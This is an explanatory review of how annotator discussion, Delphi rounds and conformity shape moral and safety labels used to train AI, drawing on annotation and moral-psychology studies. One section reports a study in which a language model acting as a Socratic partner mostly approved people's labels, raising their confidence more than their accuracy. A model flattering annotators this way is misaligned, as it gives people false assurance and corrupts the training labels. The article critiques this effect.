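# Group Discussion, Delphi Rounds and Polarization in the Collection of Moral Labels

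## Moral labels and the ways a group can influence them

A moral label is a recorded judgment that an action, a text or a reply is right, wrong, acceptable or harmful. An annotator makes this judgment about an item, such as a comment from an online forum or a chatbot's answer to a question about medicines. A safety label is one made under a written policy about harm. Annotators often disagree, and some projects let them discuss a case or see one another's answers before the label is final. This contact can change the labels through better reasons, social pressure, or a mixture of the two that is hard to separate afterwards.

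Developers of AI systems use these labels as training data, as reward signals (scores that push a model toward some replies and away from others during training) and as the basis for evaluating models, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Language models now do some of this labeling too, though most research on group influence concerns people.

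### Why annotators normally work alone

Usually, several annotators label the same item separately, and the project then combines their answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the common methods, which are a majority vote for yes-or-no labels and an average for ratings on a scale. Other projects have another person, called an adjudicator, read the conflicting labels and decide.

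Annotators work alone partly because of cost. Crowdsourcing platforms split the work into small tasks and spread them over many remote workers, whom they tend to treat as interchangeable, as Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) argue in *CrowdWorkSheets*. Bringing five of those workers together to discuss one comment would be slow and expensive. Separate work also helps check quality. Careless and fraudulent answers are common in crowdsourcing, and if two strangers give the same label without conferring, the match is some evidence that both of them read the item. It is much weaker evidence if one of them saw the other's answer first. Both reasons rest on the hope that the majority of several independent answers will match the "ground truth", the one correct label. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, call this standard practice, but doubt that a correct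 label always exists when the question is whether a comment is toxic.

Agreement among separate annotators is weaker evidence than many projects assume. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way. Annotators who work alone can also still be influenced by the requester. According to Díaz and colleagues, when an item is ambiguous, workers are likely to guess what the requester would want instead of resolving the ambiguity themselves.

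Some teams choose to allow contact between annotators. Three of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed mentioned having to decide how much annotators should coordinate, from independent labeling to consensus. A project can also allow contact about the labeling rules but not about individual cases. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), a pilot of about 50 samples revealed gaps in the guidelines, which the team closed through questions and answers. Five annotators then labeled each item independently.

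### Four reasons for disagreement

Suppose a chatbot tells a user the highest safe dose of a common painkiller, and five annotators split over whether the reply is harmful. One of them may have made a slip, such as rating the user's question instead of the reply. They may lack a fact, such as whether the user had earlier mentioned wanting to hurt himself. The rule may be unclear, for example if the policy forbids "medical advice" but nobody wrote down whether a dose printed on the packet counts. Finally, the annotators may have the same facts and read the rule the same way, but disagree about how to weigh an adult's freedom to know against the danger to a few users.

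Researchers make similar distinctions under different names. Harvey and colleagues call the four cases error, impossibility, ambiguity and subjectivity, and add a fifth for annotators who come from the wrong population. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of variation into data, task and annotator, and separates systematic from random variation. The distinctions are not always sharp. Oesterling and colleagues warn that clarifying a vague policy often means making a moral choice, so what looks like an unclear rule may be an unnoticed conflict of values.

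Discussion can fairly easily remove disagreement caused by a slip, because someone points it out and the annotator corrects it. It can supply a missing fact only if a member of the group happens to know it, and five people who have all seen the same stripped-down comment may have nothing to tell each other. When a rule is unclear, a group can settle on one reading, but the next group may settle on another unless someone writes the decision into the guidelines. Discussion may not resolve a conflict of values. An argument may lead a member to weigh things differently, but the conflict may also persist, unreported, after the recorded disagreement disappears. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in statistical terms between disagreement that shrinks as annotators get more context, expertise or time and disagreement that stays constant however much they get.

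How much disagreement falls into each class varies with the task. The annotators behind *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, reviewed and classified their own disagreements. Depending on the question, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* gives less direct evidence. All five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of items, which the paper takes as a sign that unclear guidelines were not the main problem. That inference is weak, because a rule with two natural readings would produce splits of three against two, not five different answers.

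In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether the remedy for uncertainty in a group's labels has to match its cause. For each item, they measured how unsure individual annotators were and how much the annotators disagreed with each other. Among the 10% of online comments whose toxicity individual annotators were least sure about, added context reduced that uncertainty by 25.7%. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines written from a deliberation reduced disagreement by 11.2%. Adding context to every comment, rather than only where it was needed, raised disagreement by 3.54%. The 11.2% reduction is the effect of written guidelines that came out of discussion, not of discussion alone.

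### Forms of contact

Contact between annotators can be slight or intense. From weakest to strongest, the main forms are these:

1. Seeing the distribution of answers. An annotator learns how many others chose each label and nothing more. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, did this with a picture of 100 small human figures colored by verdict.
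2. Seeing anonymous reasons. The annotator now has arguments to weigh but does not know whose they are. Delphi procedures, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, work at this level or the one before it.
3. Hearing named answers in turn. Each member states a label in front of the others, so that later speakers know who said what, and know that the others will hear them.
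4. Open discussion. Members can question each other, reply, repeat themselves and talk for as long as the others let them.
5. Discussion that must end in one answer. The group cannot finish until every member either agrees or stops objecting.

The order reflects how many routes of influence are open, which does not always predict the size of the effect. A page of good anonymous arguments might well sway people more than four named answers given without reasons.

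### Five annotators before and after a discussion

Suppose the five annotators rate the harmfulness of the painkiller reply from 0 to 10. Working alone, they give 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. After discussing the reply, and while still sitting together, they give 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. Four measures describe the change.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Variance (mean squared distance from the group's own mean) | 0.56 | 0.40 |
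| Distance of the mean from the scale's midpoint, 5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Annotators at 7 or above | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fall in variance is convergence, meaning that the ratings are closer together than before. The growing distance from the midpoint is group polarization, a move further in the direction the group already leaned. The last row assumes that the project counts a rating of 7 or more as a vote for "harmful". The majority label is then the same before and after the discussion, so a dataset that keeps only that label would show no change, whereas one that keeps the share of votes would show a rise from 60% to 100% "harmful". This matters if, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, the share of annotators who call a comment toxic is itself the best description of how toxic the comment is.

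None of this shows why the ratings rose. One annotator may have noticed that the reply gave an adult dose although the user had mentioned a child, and the others looked again and saw that she was right. Or the annotator who started at 8 may have spoken first and at length, and the others raised their ratings to end the discussion. Either could have led to ratings of 7, 8, 8, 8, 9. Without a record of individual answers, nobody can tell who changed their rating, so the annotator who began at 8 may be the one who now gives a 7.

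The 9 is a small clue, since at least one person must have gone beyond every initial rating to give it. It is not conclusive, because someone may have said "nine" during the discussion and influenced a colleague, or the same annotator might have given a 9 on any second reading.

### Asking again in private

One remedy is a private-group-private design. Each member first answers alone, the group then discusses the item and records an answer, and each member finally answers again in private.

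Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, applied the design to moral dilemmas, following a procedure from Myers and Kaplan (1976). The journal version is Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2022). In the first of two experiments, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five read 16 scenarios. They had 90 seconds to rate the moral acceptability of each one alone, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of the scenarios for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each. Finally, everyone rated all 16 again in private. The agreed ratings differed from the private ratings made before and after the discussion, but the two sets of private ratings did not differ from each other. Without the second set, people would have seemed to have changed their minds.

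If the annotators who rated the painkiller reply go back to 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 once they are alone, they changed their answers only in public. Psychologists call this normative conformity, which means changing an answer to gain the approval of others. If they stay at 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, their private opinions changed too. They may have accepted an argument, or they may have concluded that the others probably knew better, which is informational conformity. Keshmirian notes that both explanations predict the same private answers. Comparing the discussion with a condition in which people see only the others' answers, without reasons, would help to separate them.

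Asking people why they changed is of limited help. Chen and colleagues analyzed 2,744 written explanations from their participants and concluded that they could not use these to distinguish conformity from selective attention or several other processes.

### The retest control

People also change their answers without any contact with others. They read more carefully or less carefully the second time, or use the scale a little differently after a dozen other items. A retest control is a comparison group that answers twice without contact, and it shows how much of a change would have happened anyway.

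*Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that annotation projects should measure how often an annotator gives the same item the same label twice, and finds that few do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, reported such a measurement.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why a control group is useful. Their 2,159 participants each judged two everyday disputes from an online forum, saying whether the person who posted the story was at fault and how confident they were. One group then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, while the control group sorted the story by topic. Everyone then answered again. In the first group, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the verdict changed or the confidence fell, compared with 5.3% in the control group. About a third of the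 weakening in the first group would therefore have happened anyway, and the remaining 10.6 percentage points are the effect of seeing how many forum users agreed.

In Keshmirian's first experiment, participants also rated twice the eight scenarios their group did not discuss, and these served as a retest control. This design compares people with themselves, so it needs no separate control group. But a principle that comes up in discussing one case can carry over to the undiscussed cases, which would make the effect of discussion look too small. The second experiment, held online, had no such control because the groups discussed all eight of its scenarios.

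A comparison group with no contact and a private re-rating together make it possible to divide the 1.2-point rise in the painkiller example into three parts. Suppose a second set of annotators starts at the same mean of 6.8, has no contact, and averages 7.2 on the second reading, while the original five average 7.4 when asked again in private. Rereading then accounts for 0.4 of the rise. Another 0.2 is a private change that came from the discussion, whether by argument or by deference, and the remaining 0.6 appeared only while the others were in the room. A real study would need many groups to estimate these parts, because in a group of five, one annotator who moves by two points shifts the mean by 0.4.

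## Convergence through argument

Convergence through argument means that annotators move closer together because at least one of them changes a private judgment for a reason and keeps the change when alone. A reason is something about the item or the rule, such as an overlooked sentence, a missing fact or a consideration about who might get hurt. Suppose one of the five annotators raises her rating of the painkiller reply from 6 to 8 because a colleague points out that the user had mentioned a child. If she would still give it an 8 alone the next day, the argument has convinced her. The fact that three colleagues chose 8 is not a reason in this sense, though it is sometimes sensible to take it into account.

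Two annotators who start at 4 and 8 may record a 6 as a compromise without either changing their mind. In private, they would go back to 4 and 8. An annotator gives way when she adopts the others' answer because it is theirs, whether to please them, to finish the task, or in deference to what she supposes is their better knowledge. A private re-rating reveals compromise and politeness but cannot distinguish deference from persuasion. To show that a reason persuaded her, one would need to know whether she would have changed her rating after reading it without knowing who wrote it or how many people agreed with it.

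People can also sincerely accept a bad argument and hold on to it for years. This problem appeared early in annotation research.

### Written counterarguments

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) used a task with an answer key, which made it possible to check whether annotators who changed their minds were right to do so. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a person had lived in a particular place. Under the task's rules, working in a city did not count as living there, but annotators could assume that someone who held national office had lived in the country. The experiments used 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard. A majority vote got only 58% of them right, and hiring more than three or four voters per sentence brought almost no improvement, because most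 people were wrong on many of the sentences.

The workers never meet in this procedure. A worker first answers the question, and may then have to explain her answer in writing. She then reads the explanation for the opposite answer, if an earlier worker has left one, and can change her answer.

In one experiment, 51 workers only answered, while 116 went through all three steps. Accuracy was 59% in the first group and 71% in the second, but the second group had already reached 66% before reading any counterarguments. Seven of the twelve points therefore seem to come from having to write down a reason, though Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the longer procedure had kept a different sort of worker. A project that wants more careful labels might still get a good part of the benefit by asking for explanations, without any contact between annotators.

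Counterarguments did not always make workers more accurate. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer after reading a bad argument as abandoned a wrong answer after reading a sound one. Showing people arguments for both sides before they answered did not improve accuracy either. In a later test on five sentences, workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading a fellow worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading an expert argument written by the researchers. About the same share of changes led to the correct answer in both cases.

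*MicroTalk* addressed this problem by selecting workers who wrote more complex explanations, as measured by a standard readability formula. These workers were right 63% of the time before reconsidering and 78% afterwards. Other workers started out about as accurate but improved less. With this filter and a statistical method that weights workers by their estimated reliability, the full procedure reached 84% accuracy. The same statistical method without any arguments reached 64% at the same cost.

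The filter seems hard to apply to moral labels. Drapeau and colleagues knew it worked because they had the right answers, but a project that labels replies as harmful or acceptable usually has no answer key. Choosing annotators by the complexity of their prose would also probably favor the more educated ones, whose moral views may differ from everyone else's.

### Which disagreements live discussion resolved

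In *MicroTalk*, workers could read an objection but not reply to it. Later systems let workers reply to each other. One of these, *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019), pairs workers for arguments of several turns. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) is the most informative study of live discussion because it examines which disagreements discussion can settle.

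The researchers recruited 316 workers for two tasks. The objective task used 40 sentences from *MicroTalk* about where people had lived or died. In the subjective task, workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. This task used 40 short reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two.

Each worker labeled ten items alone. The system then formed groups of three in which exactly one member disagreed with the other two. Each group discussed the disputed item by text chat, under invented names, and everyone had to post at least one comment in each of two rounds. Each worker then chose a final label without seeing the others' new answers, and could also mark the case "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if all members separately chose the same one of the two original labels. Some people dropped out, so the analysis covers 206 groups of three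 who were split two to one and 102 pairs who disagreed.

Participants had little reason to compromise, since they didn't have to agree on a joint answer. But the payment gave them one. Schaekermann and colleagues promised everyone a bonus of 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the correct answer, so a dissenter who held out could cost the other members money.

The study also had two comparison groups of a kind most other studies lack. In one, 24 workers relabeled the items with no new information. In the other, 26 workers learned who had disagreed with them but could not discuss it. The workers who discussed the items became detectably more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers, while neither comparison group did. They also outperformed both comparison groups. This suggests that accuracy improved because workers exchanged reasons, not just because they took a second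 look or knew that others disagreed.

This result is not proof, because the comparison groups were small and live discussion adds social pressure as well as arguments. That pressure could also raise accuracy if majorities were usually right. The scores excluded every "irresolvable" answer, so they would overstate the benefit of discussion if it led people to choose that answer for the hardest sentences. The result also applies only to the objective task, since the sarcasm task has no answer key.

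To find out what made a disagreement resolvable, Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers after the discussion to pick the sources of their disagreement from a list. In the statistical model, the odds of resolution were almost 90% lower when every member of a group called the case subjective than when none did. They were about 77% lower when every member cited a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. The workers' comments were consistent with this. Some said that they had overlooked part of the sentence until someone pointed it out, or that rereading the written definition had settled the matter. Others had got stuck because the answer "depends on how people view sarcasm."

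This fits the idea that discussion removes slips and misreadings more easily than conflicts of values. But the workers named the sources of their disagreement after they had talked, and failing to agree may have been part of the reason groups called a case subjective. The task made no significant difference once the model controlled for the other factors, and disagreements about sarcasm were, if anything, slightly easier to resolve.

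In groups split two against one, the original majority prevailed about half the time. This is weaker evidence than Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that their procedure discouraged groupthink, the habit of falling in with the majority. The cases in which the majority did not prevail include all those that stayed unresolved, as well as those in which the dissenter won the others over. Many of the dissenters who did come round to the majority could have been conforming.

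### A language model in place of colleagues

Live discussion is slow and hard to organize. In the study just described, each stage began an hour after the last, and about a fifth of the workers did not finish. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, therefore replaced the other annotators with a language model. They told Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to question people in the manner of Socrates, asking for evidence and probing their reasoning. They also told it to stay impartial and use no outside knowledge.

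The 133 participants each labeled one review and one sentence from the 2018 study, chatted with the model about both, and labeled them again. They changed 23.9% of their labels on the sentences but only 6.2% on the reviews. Of the labels, 71 had a known correct answer. Participants got 38 of these right (53.5%) before the chat and 46 (64.8%) after it.

Khadar and colleagues compare this with the stored data from Schaekermann and colleagues, where accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%, and conclude that the model did better than live discussion. The comparison is unfair. Everyone in the new study discussed every item, but the stored data include labels that never went to discussion because too few people disagreed, so workers had little reason to change them. This may also be why the same data show hardly any improvement in this comparison but a clear one in the original paper.

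The new study also did not include people who relabeled the items without a chat. Workers in *MicroTalk* were seven points more accurate when they merely had to write an explanation, so a good part of the 11-point gain might have come from explaining, regardless of who or what was listening.

A further problem is that all of the gain came from sentences that did not express the relation. On those, the number of correct labels rose from 20 to 29, while on the others it fell from 18 to 17. Khadar and colleagues report that the model's arguments sometimes misled people by requiring a relation to be stated outright, when the rules allow some inferences. They describe such mistakes as rare, but pushing people to reject relations that were not stated outright would have raised accuracy on this set of sentences for the wrong reason.

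Confidence rose more than accuracy did. Participants were "very sure" of 57.5% of their labels before the chat and 85.3% after it. The model's most common kind of message was approval of the participant's label, and although most people liked the experience, one compared it to an echo chamber. If five annotators disagree about the moral label for a reply, and each then has a conversation that ends in approval, the project will have the same five labels from people who are more sure of them. The study could not show whether this happens, because it measured how individuals changed, not whether people who labeled the same item agreed more afterwards.

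### Discussion that ends in a rule

Discussion can also improve the instructions instead of settling a label. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) observed that complete guidelines are very hard to write, even for concepts that seem simple. Honest workers then understand the same concept differently, and a project that screens out people with unusual answers may reject good work. According to Khadar and colleagues, *Revolt* built on *MicroTalk* by letting annotators describe the items they disagreed on, which produced richer guidelines.

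In the *Judgment Sieve* study, Chen and Zhang used group discussion solely to produce new rating guidelines. Forty paid participants, in groups of two or three, each rated an item and then saw one another's ratings on a shared scale. They discussed why they differed and could leave only after someone had proposed a general rule that would prevent similar disagreements. The researchers removed duplicates and added five rules to the instructions for rating toxic comments and six to those for rating how similar two words are. New annotators were then given these rules and rated the items.

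Annotators in this study marked the whole range of ratings they would accept, and disagreement was high when their ranges overlapped less than expected by chance. On the most disputed tenth of the items, the new rules reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word similarity, about twice the 11.2% already mentioned for toxicity. Chen and Zhang suspect that disagreements about toxicity are harder to resolve, and the rules suggest why. One word similarity rule, that antonyms such as "light" and "dark" count as similar, is a convention anyone can follow once they know it. But one toxicity rule was that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic, and two people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may well disagree about whether it is condescending.

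Both figures rest on very few items. Each task had 50, so the most disputed tenth was five word pairs and five comments. Items picked for an extreme score also tend to score less extremely the next time, whatever happens in between. However, the new rules probably had some effect of their own, because disagreement did not fall significantly among a separate set of annotators who rated the same items with added context instead. Across all 50 items, the new rules made no significant difference in either task, and average disagreement rose slightly.

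Written rules also produce a different kind of agreement. The people in the discussions may have convinced each other, but the later annotators followed an instruction without hearing the arguments, and might return to their own views of condescension if it were deleted. This is fine if the labels are meant to show how a policy applies, but if they are meant to show what people consider harmful, they will partly reflect the rule instead of the annotators' own judgment.

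Annotators can change the rating scale in this way too. In Rizvi (2025), *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, annotators labeled possibly anti-autistic sentences alone and later met to relabel sentences together and simplify the labeling scheme.

### Moral dilemmas discussed in groups of four

Toxicity is the closest thing to a moral label in these annotation experiments. The best evidence on discussion of openly moral questions comes from a laboratory study. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, assigned 200 people to groups of four and gave them ten sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. Participants first rated alone how appropriate the harm would be, from 1 ("absolutely morally inappropriate") to 8 ("absolutely morally appropriate"). Each group then sat face to face and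 had 140 seconds per dilemma to share their views and agree on one rating. Immediately afterwards, each participant had 30 seconds to enter a final private rating. After equipment failures, 47 groups remained for analysis.

The average variance of the private ratings within a group fell from 5.9 to 3.4, and the distance between members' private ratings and the group's agreed rating roughly halved. These are large effects for about two minutes of talk. The two findings partly overlap, because the agreed rating will often lie near the middle of the group, and members who move closer together then also move closer to it.

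The remaining variance of 3.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 points on an eight-point scale, down from 2.4. If everyone had privately accepted the rating their group had just agreed on, the variance would have been zero. More than half of the original variance remained, so for many participants the agreed rating must have been at least partly a compromise. An annotation project that recorded only the group's answer would have lost this information.

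Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory also measured blood oxygen in the participants' brains during the discussions. Groups whose members' activity rose and fell together in the left inferior frontal gyrus moved slightly more toward their agreed rating. The link was statistically weak (p = 0.048) and appeared in only one of the two blood-oxygen signals. The researchers had reasons to prefer that signal, but the result needs replication. Even a solid correlation would not show whether people were weighing arguments, because shared attention could also produce it, as the researchers acknowledge.

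They conclude that exchanging arguments drove the convergence, in contrast to earlier experiments in which people merely learned what a majority thought. The design does not support that contrast because no groups saw each other's ratings without discussing them, and none simply rated the dilemmas twice. Everyone heard the answers and the reasons together, with instructions to agree. The final ratings were private, which rules out pure politeness toward the group, but participants entered them seconds after agreeing, while still facing the others. Deferring to the other three would have produced the same ratings as being persuaded by a new reason.

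The result is also compatible with Keshmirian's experiment, even though private ratings there did not differ before and after discussion. An average can return to its starting point while individual ratings stay closer together than they were before.

A better test would need at least three kinds of groups: some whose members see only each other's ratings, some whose members read only the reasons, without learning how many people hold each view, and some that discuss freely. It would collect private ratings again a week later. It could also add new dilemmas that involve the same principle. These would help distinguish people who have accepted that it is wrong to use a person as a means from people who only remember that the group settled on a 3, because only the first group should be able to apply the principle to a case they never discussed.

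### Discussion among language models

Several language models can also label the same item, read one another's reasons and answer again. Khadar and colleagues found that a model talking to people sometimes approved poor reasoning and at other times pressed a view too hard. Two models with these habits could agree quickly without a good argument on either side. Khadar and colleagues also warn that models lean toward majority views because of their training data. If so, a discussion among models may never produce the objection that a person from a minority group would have raised. Copies of a single model are also likely to misread an item in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence for the label.

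The definition of convergence through argument is hard to apply to models. A person who goes home after a discussion remembers the reasons and can think them over. A model that relabels the item in a new session without the transcript retains nothing from the discussion, so it will return to its initial pattern of answers however good the arguments were. If the session includes the transcript, the model is still exposed to the other models' answers and so is not labeling alone in the relevant sense.

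Testing whether reasons or vote counts change labels is hard with people but easy with models. A project can show a model the reasons in one new session, with every label and vote count removed, and only the vote count in another. It can repeat both many times and add sessions with no new information as a retest control. If the labels change when the model is shown the vote count but not when it is shown the reasons, the agreement did not come from argument.

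## Conformity: agreement without persuasion

People also change their answers when they learn how others answered but hear no reasons. Conformity means moving one's answer toward other people's answers because they gave them. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but each participant sat with a group of actors posing as fellow participants, who all gave the same wrong answer on certain trials. According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, about a third of participants' answers on those trials matched the wrong majority, and three-quarters of participants went along at least once. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists several recent replications, one of which found almost the same rate, 33%.

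Asch also asked his participants why they had gone along. According to *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023), most said either that they thought they had misread the lines or that they did not want to look out of step. These answers roughly match the distinction between informational and normative conformity, which *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) traces to Deutsch and Gerard (1955). Conformity is informational when participants think they have misjudged the lines, and normative when they can see that the second line is right but say "the third" to fit in.

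Informational conformity makes sense when people compare the lengths of lines, because a ruler would show who was right and several people's judgments are usually more reliable than one person's. People disagree about whether others can know better about moral questions in this way. On one view, some moral answers are correct whatever anyone thinks. If so, agreement among four people who reached the same verdict separately is some evidence for it, provided that people like them are right more often than wrong. On another view, a moral judgment expresses what a person values, so the answers of four colleagues reveal their values and give a fifth no reason to revise her own.

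Moral labels make this harder because they mix several questions. If four colleagues have marked the painkiller reply as harmful, the fifth annotator might reasonably infer that they noticed something she missed about the user, or know that the project reads "medical advice" broadly. But they may instead care less than she does about an adult's freedom to know, and she can't tell from a four-to-one count which explanation is right.

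The wish for approval may also be stronger in moral cases. People might think worse of a colleague's character if she called a cruel reply acceptable, but few would if she misjudged the length of a line.

### Moral judgments in front of a group

Kundu and Cummins (2013) applied Asch's procedure to moral dilemmas. Their 33 participants decided privately or among confederates whether actions were permissible. According to Bocian and colleagues, participants moved toward the confederates' view on both permissible and impermissible actions. A sample this small gives at best a rough estimate of the effect's size.

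*Conformorality* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) compared violations of moral, social and decency norms. Participants conformed least on the moral norms but still conformed, especially when the social presence of the others was high. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues report no conformity effect when participants only read the confederates' answers on a screen and replied digitally.

The lower rate for moral norms may reflect more stable judgments rather than greater resistance to pressure. Capuano and Chekroun note that judgments about moral norms were also more stable between the study's two measurements. If people repeat their moral answers more reliably even when alone, fewer of them will change their answers in front of a group. Only a retest control for each type of norm can separate the two explanations. The same review describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2016) with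 132 four-year-olds, who conformed more on social rules than on moral ones but no less on moral questions than on a visual task.

Bocian and colleagues ran the experiments that most resemble relabeling. In the first, 103 students in Poland read 20 short descriptions of questionable behavior at home, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula over bad grades, and judged whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later they judged the same people aloud, after three confederates who always gave the opposite of the participant's earlier answer. Participants reversed 43% of their judgments. In the second experiment, 138 students in Britain gave their second answers in virtual reality alongside three avatars, and reversed 28% of their judgments. The rate was 30% when the experimenters said that people controlled the avatars and 26% when they said that AI did, but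 this difference was not statistically significant.

Neither experiment had a retest control, as Bocian and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap because the confederates always contradicted the participant's earlier answer, so every change of mind counted as conformity, whatever its cause. The researchers reply that moral judgments are fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 over six to eight days. But if a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, that correlation means 15% to 20% of them change their answer. At that rate, more than half of the reversals in virtual reality would have happened anyway. This estimate is rough because the researchers picked ambiguous cases, which would raise the rate of spontaneous switching, but only 7 of the 103 live participants changed their answer on one case, so the rate cannot be that high for every case.

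The paper's statistical test does not settle whether participants conformed. It compares the number of people who switched from "good" to "bad" with the number who switched the other way, and confederates who always contradict the first answer could cause equal numbers of both. More than half of the live participants changed their answers about a cheerleader who booed her own team, yet the test result for that case was not significant (p = 0.894).

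The difference between 43% and 28% is better evidence of conformity. Spontaneous switching should be about as common in both experiments, so the live confederates probably had some effect of their own, although the two groups of participants also came from different countries. Bocian and colleagues see the similar rates for "human" and "AI" avatars as a sign of informational conformity, since few people want an algorithm's approval. But the rates would also be similar if most of the reversals in virtual reality were spontaneous.

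### Four confederates in a video meeting

Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each person only once. They randomly assigned 120 adults to answer moral dilemmas either alone with the experimenter or in a video meeting with four confederates. In the meetings, everyone answered aloud, and the real participant always answered last. On the eight test dilemmas, all four confederates contradicted the answer most people had given in earlier research. The other four dilemmas were fillers to make the meeting look natural. Nobody guessed the purpose of the study.

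| Is it acceptable to ... | Confederates' answer | "Yes" alone | "Yes" in the group | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop a colleague from taking a comatose patient's organs? | No | 70% | 60% | 0.169 |
| stop a colleague from torturing an art thief? | No | 77% | 63% | 0.082 |
| shoot a dying sailor so that the crew has enough oxygen? | No | 68% | 57% | 0.129 |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing? | No | 78% | 62% | 0.037 |
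| keep a dictator from eating food that would kill him? | Yes | 60% | 68% | 0.223 |
| end a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two patients nausea? | Yes | 5% | 23% | 0.004 |
| give up a daughter to sexual exploitation to feed the family? | Yes | 0% | 17% | 0.001 |
| kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others? | Yes | 0% | 15% | 0.003 |

In the dialysis case, a woman with food poisoning will die unless she stays on a clinic's only free machine for 24 hours. Two other patients also need the machine, and without their usual sessions they may feel seriously nauseous for two days. Of the people who answered alone, 5% thought it acceptable to end the woman's session, compared with 23% of those who had just heard four people say yes. If the two groups were equal in size, that is 14 people instead of 3. About three-quarters of those who heard the four strangers still disagreed with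 them face to face. Some of the extra 11 who agreed may have thought they had misunderstood the case, and others may have disliked being the only one to object.

All eight shifts went in the expected direction, and four were statistically significant. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the chance of all eight going the expected way would be 1 in 256. The same people answered all the dilemmas, so the shifts were not fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. The individual results are less secure, because a strict correction for running eight tests would leave only the last three rows of the table significant.

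The confederates changed what people said in the experiment, but nobody answered again in private, so it is unclear whether they also changed what people thought.

### Deontological and utilitarian majorities

In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) told participants what percentage of people had chosen each answer to a set of dilemmas. They reported that participants conformed to deontological majorities but not to utilitarian ones. They attributed this to reputation, arguing that people who refuse to do harm for a greater good seem more trustworthy, so others are readier to agree with them. If the effect held generally, showing annotators the majority's answer would push labels only toward refusing to do harm.

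The video-meeting data do not fit this claim. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues classify the four dilemmas on which the confederates said no as deontological pressure, and the other four as utilitarian pressure. The average shift was about 13 percentage points under deontological pressure and between 14 and 15 under utilitarian pressure.

But the labels "deontological" and "utilitarian" fit only half of the dilemmas. A deontologist would recommend saving the dictator, and letting a woman die to spare two people nausea is not utilitarian by any ordinary count. Forbidding someone to stop a colleague from torturing a thief or taking a patient's organs is not deontological either. The four clear cases still contradict the claim. The deontological majority lowered acceptance by 11 points for shooting the sailor and 16 for breaking the boy's arm. The utilitarian majority raised it by 17 points for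 exploiting the daughter and 15 for killing the healthy patient.

Nobody accepted either of those last two actions when answering alone, so acceptance could only rise, and nine or ten people saying yes was enough for a clearly significant result. An 11-point shift on the sailor dilemma, where opinion was already divided, was not significant. The smaller p-values under utilitarian pressure therefore don't show that utilitarian pressure is stronger. The data also cannot show how a utilitarian majority would affect answers to a dilemma that divides people evenly, which is the kind annotators are most likely to disagree about.

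Fedorov (2024), in *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity*, used displayed percentages to test the claim in three experiments in Russia. In the first two, 72 and 130 participants judged 12 test dilemmas. Some saw that 75% to 85% of people had answered yes, others saw that the same share had answered no, and a control group saw no percentages. A utilitarian majority added about one utilitarian answer out of 12, while a deontological majority had no detectable effect, which is the reverse of Bostyn and Roets's result.

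Most people already gave deontological answers to these dilemmas, so Fedorov suspected that a deontological majority had little room to move them. In the third experiment, with 143 people, he first found which answer a control group preferred on each dilemma, then showed new participants a majority for the opposite answer. Deontological and utilitarian majorities now swayed people to a similar degree. Women responded about half as strongly as men to utilitarian majorities, but only on dilemmas about what a third person should do. Fedorov suggests that this difference might help explain the original finding, since 75 of the 91 participants in Bostyn and Roets's first experiment were women.

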